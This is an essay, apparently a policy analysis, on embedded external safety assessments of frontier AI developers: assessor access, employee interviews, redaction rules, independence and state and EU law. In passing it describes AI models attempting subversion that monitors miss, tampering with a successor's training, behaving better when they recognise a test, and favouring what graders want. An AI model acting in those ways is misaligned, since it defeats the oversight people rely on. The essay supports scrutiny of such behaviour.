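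The third claim is also a claim of absence, so it takes a lot of evidence to support. Suppose a model attempts subversion in one of every 100,000 internal sessions. An assessor who reads 10,000 sessions chosen at random has about a 10% chance of seeing an attempt. For a 95% chance, the assessor would need to read about 300,000 sessions and recognise an attempt on sight. The assessor could find attempts faster by reading sessions that a monitor has flagged, but those sessions don't include the attempts the monitor missed.

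For the first of two stages, OpenAI said it would give Apollo "selected" models, including unreleased ones, and saved versions from different points in training. Apollo would also get relevant training data and test results, records of changes made during training, the monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged, and the tools and computing power to run its own tests. Researchers would be available to explain this material. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had far less access. In one auditing game, an AI auditor caught many more harmful models when it had the training data, so reviewers have good reason to press for this kind of access. But because OpenAI promised only "selected" models, it can still decide which models and versions Apollo examines.

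### Talking to employees

METR's questions to Anthropic's staff led to a correction of a claim about Claude Opus 4's training that had looked correct in writing. Von Arx told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing." An assessor who could read everything but talk to nobody would have to guess which of many files contains the problem.

Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

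The rule may protect secrets, but it is likely to deter the people an assessor most needs to hear from. Suppose an engineer at Larch's developer knows that somebody ran three sets of test requests and published only the best result. The engineer may not want to tell an assessor if the company has to be told about the conversation first. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings expose the risks of self-policing. Koch is an advocate who has worked at a frontier AI company and helps AI whistleblowers. But even an employee who thinks those firings were justified might hesitate to speak to an assessor under this rule.

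A simple improvement would be to let any employee speak privately to an assessor who is bound to keep technical secrets. The company could still control what the assessor publishes.

### What the assessors may publish

Apollo plans two public reports, one on what training rewarded and one on testing, internal use and whether subversion would be noticed. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

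The agreement further restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. Either OpenAI must formally confirm the information, which the agreement calls an attestation, or Apollo must establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if OpenAI attests to it or if Apollo finds the gap in the logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits the conclusions.

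This rule has merit because casual remarks are often wrong, and a company should have a chance to correct them. The published report also shows when the company has refused to confirm something. But readers won't know what OpenAI refused to confirm, so they can't tell whether it was worried or protecting a trade secret.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work. Outside testers might not have had this right a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed excerpts from contracts that made their own terms and the tester's results confidential, and that required OpenAI's written approval for any publication. Readers of the resulting report had little way to learn what the tester had been unable to check.

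Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The public could therefore learn that a released model's alignment tests were sound without hearing that the same tests had failed on its unreleased successor. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. This is a safeguard if the committee is willing to overrule the company's executives, but outsiders won't find out whether the committee is willing unless somebody publishes how the disputes were resolved.

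Anthropic's arrangement shows that good access doesn't guarantee an informative report. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, so readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Announcing reviews before they begin protects against a cruder kind of concealment, in which developers publish only the favorable ones. Suppose 1,000 safety cases are privately reviewed, 300 of them are flawed, and the reviewers find 60% of the flawed cases. If developers publish only the clean reviews, the 180 cases in which reviewers found flaws will look as though nobody examined them. If everyone knows which reviews took place, readers can treat a missing report as a warning. OpenAI deserves credit for announcing all four assessments in advance, because people will notice if Apollo's reports never appear.

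### Apollo's complaint

Less than a month into the pilot, Apollo complained publicly. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

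The two statements may not contradict each other. Meinke was describing the full scope and Chen the initial access, and OpenAI had always planned Apollo's work in two stages. OpenAI might have meant to begin with part of one model's training and widen the access later. Apollo might reasonably have taken the published list, which covered unreleased models, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, to mean what it would get at the start.

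If Meinke's description is accurate and the scope stays that narrow, Apollo could test the first claim for one stretch of training and would have very little evidence on the others. Nightingale similarly wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to test. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo therefore knew it was accepting less than it wanted, though it may not have known how limited the access would be.

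The right to complain worked as intended. Under the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, an assessor in Apollo's position might have had to either quit without explaining why or publish a report on whatever it was allowed to see.

The dispute also shows that the developer has the power in these arrangements. Apollo can embarrass OpenAI or leave, but only OpenAI can grant access. It would be fairer to write down the scope before announcing the assessment, as adversarial collaborators do with their predictions, and to have someone other than the developer, such as a court or regulator, rule on disagreements. OpenAI's board committee is closer to independent than its research managers are, but it is still part of OpenAI.

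### Do tests of finished models come too late?

The assessors' main argument for working inside a company is timing. Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

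Apollo gives three further reasons. A model can do serious damage while only the developer's staff are using it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model alone won't reveal those. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

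Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if developers accept this argument. The argument is still strong, because a review of a finished model can stop a release but can't undo an attack that happened in training. Tests of finished models remain useful for other claims. The claim about Larch, for example, concerns what novices can get from the public app, so the version on sale is the right one to test.

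Developers have serious reasons for limiting access and delaying publication. Giving assessors access to an unreleased model creates another way for thieves to reach it, and publishing the details of an unfixed weakness can help attackers exploit it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles give developers time to fix findings before publication and let them request redactions. Software projects such as curl have worked this way for years.

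The comparison works better for some findings than for others. If Transluce finds a phrase that switches off a safeguard, it should keep quiet until OpenAI has fixed it. If Apollo finds that training rewarded deception, there may be no quick fix, and publishing wouldn't help an attacker much, so a delay would mostly protect the company's reputation. The rules could set a fixed deadline for publication, such as 90 days, and let a developer extend it only when it can name the attack that publication would make easier.

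### Does refusing payment make an assessor independent?

In 2025, OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, sometimes as free use of its models, and said that payment never depended on the results. Some assessors declined payment. Transluce isn't accepting any for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

That rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but an unpaid AI assessor can still worry about losing access, just as an auditor in Gujarat could worry about losing a client. A factory there didn't need to bribe its auditor, because the auditor knew the factory could hire someone else the next year. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the six-week pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will probably be writing its report while OpenAI is deciding how much to let it see next time.

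OpenAI also has to approve the Transluce employees who take part. Screening for security risks is sensible, but the developer could give its objections to a third party, so that it couldn't reject someone for having been a harsh critic.

Some of the assessors have other ties to OpenAI. Apollo has worked with the company on several studies of scheming. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Neither fact shows bias. One of Apollo's joint studies even reported the unflattering result that OpenAI's models increasingly favoured whatever their graders seemed to want as training went on. An assessor with no history in the field would find fewer problems.

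OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" in its list of headings. In other industries, such periods make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. They would help with individual staff's conflicts of interest, but they don't change who picks the reviewing organisation.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets large developers decide whether to use outside reviewers, and they choose and pay any they use. A developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including its approach to using third parties to assess those risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It has no duty to act on what they find, although the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it breaks its own framework.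 SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which could matter to an employee who wants to talk to an assessor.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The act doesn't require an annual audit either, so the developer again chooses and pays for any review.

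Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. But Gujarat's audits were also compulsory and done by independent firms. If developers in Illinois hire and pay their own auditors, the state should expect some of the same problems unless it rechecks the auditors' work. An audit also has little effect unless somebody has to respond to it, so a useful rule would give the developer a deadline to fix each serious problem the audit finds or explain publicly why it won't.

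The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. The two main exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the developer searched early for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. The developer appoints the evaluators and would normally pay them.

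Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Under the Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. This comes closest to the conditions in Gujarat, because a public body can choose the reviewer and enforce the result. But the Commission would have to use these powers regularly, because developers won't expect a second check that almost never happens.

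According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted public oversight in the United States, arguing that the government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. An industry standards body is the obvious alternative, and assessors have already started writing standards. Transluce will describe the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations.

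Such a body could copy much of the Gujarat experiment without waiting for a new law. Developers would pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, the body would assign assessors by lottery among those with the right skills, and a second team would repeat a sample of the reviews. If developers could choose from an approved list, each would have a reason to pick the most lenient assessor.

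The body would also need power over its members. FINRA, a private regulator funded largely by the American brokerage industry, can fine or expel brokers, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, whereas an AI developer that disliked a finding could simply leave a voluntary body.
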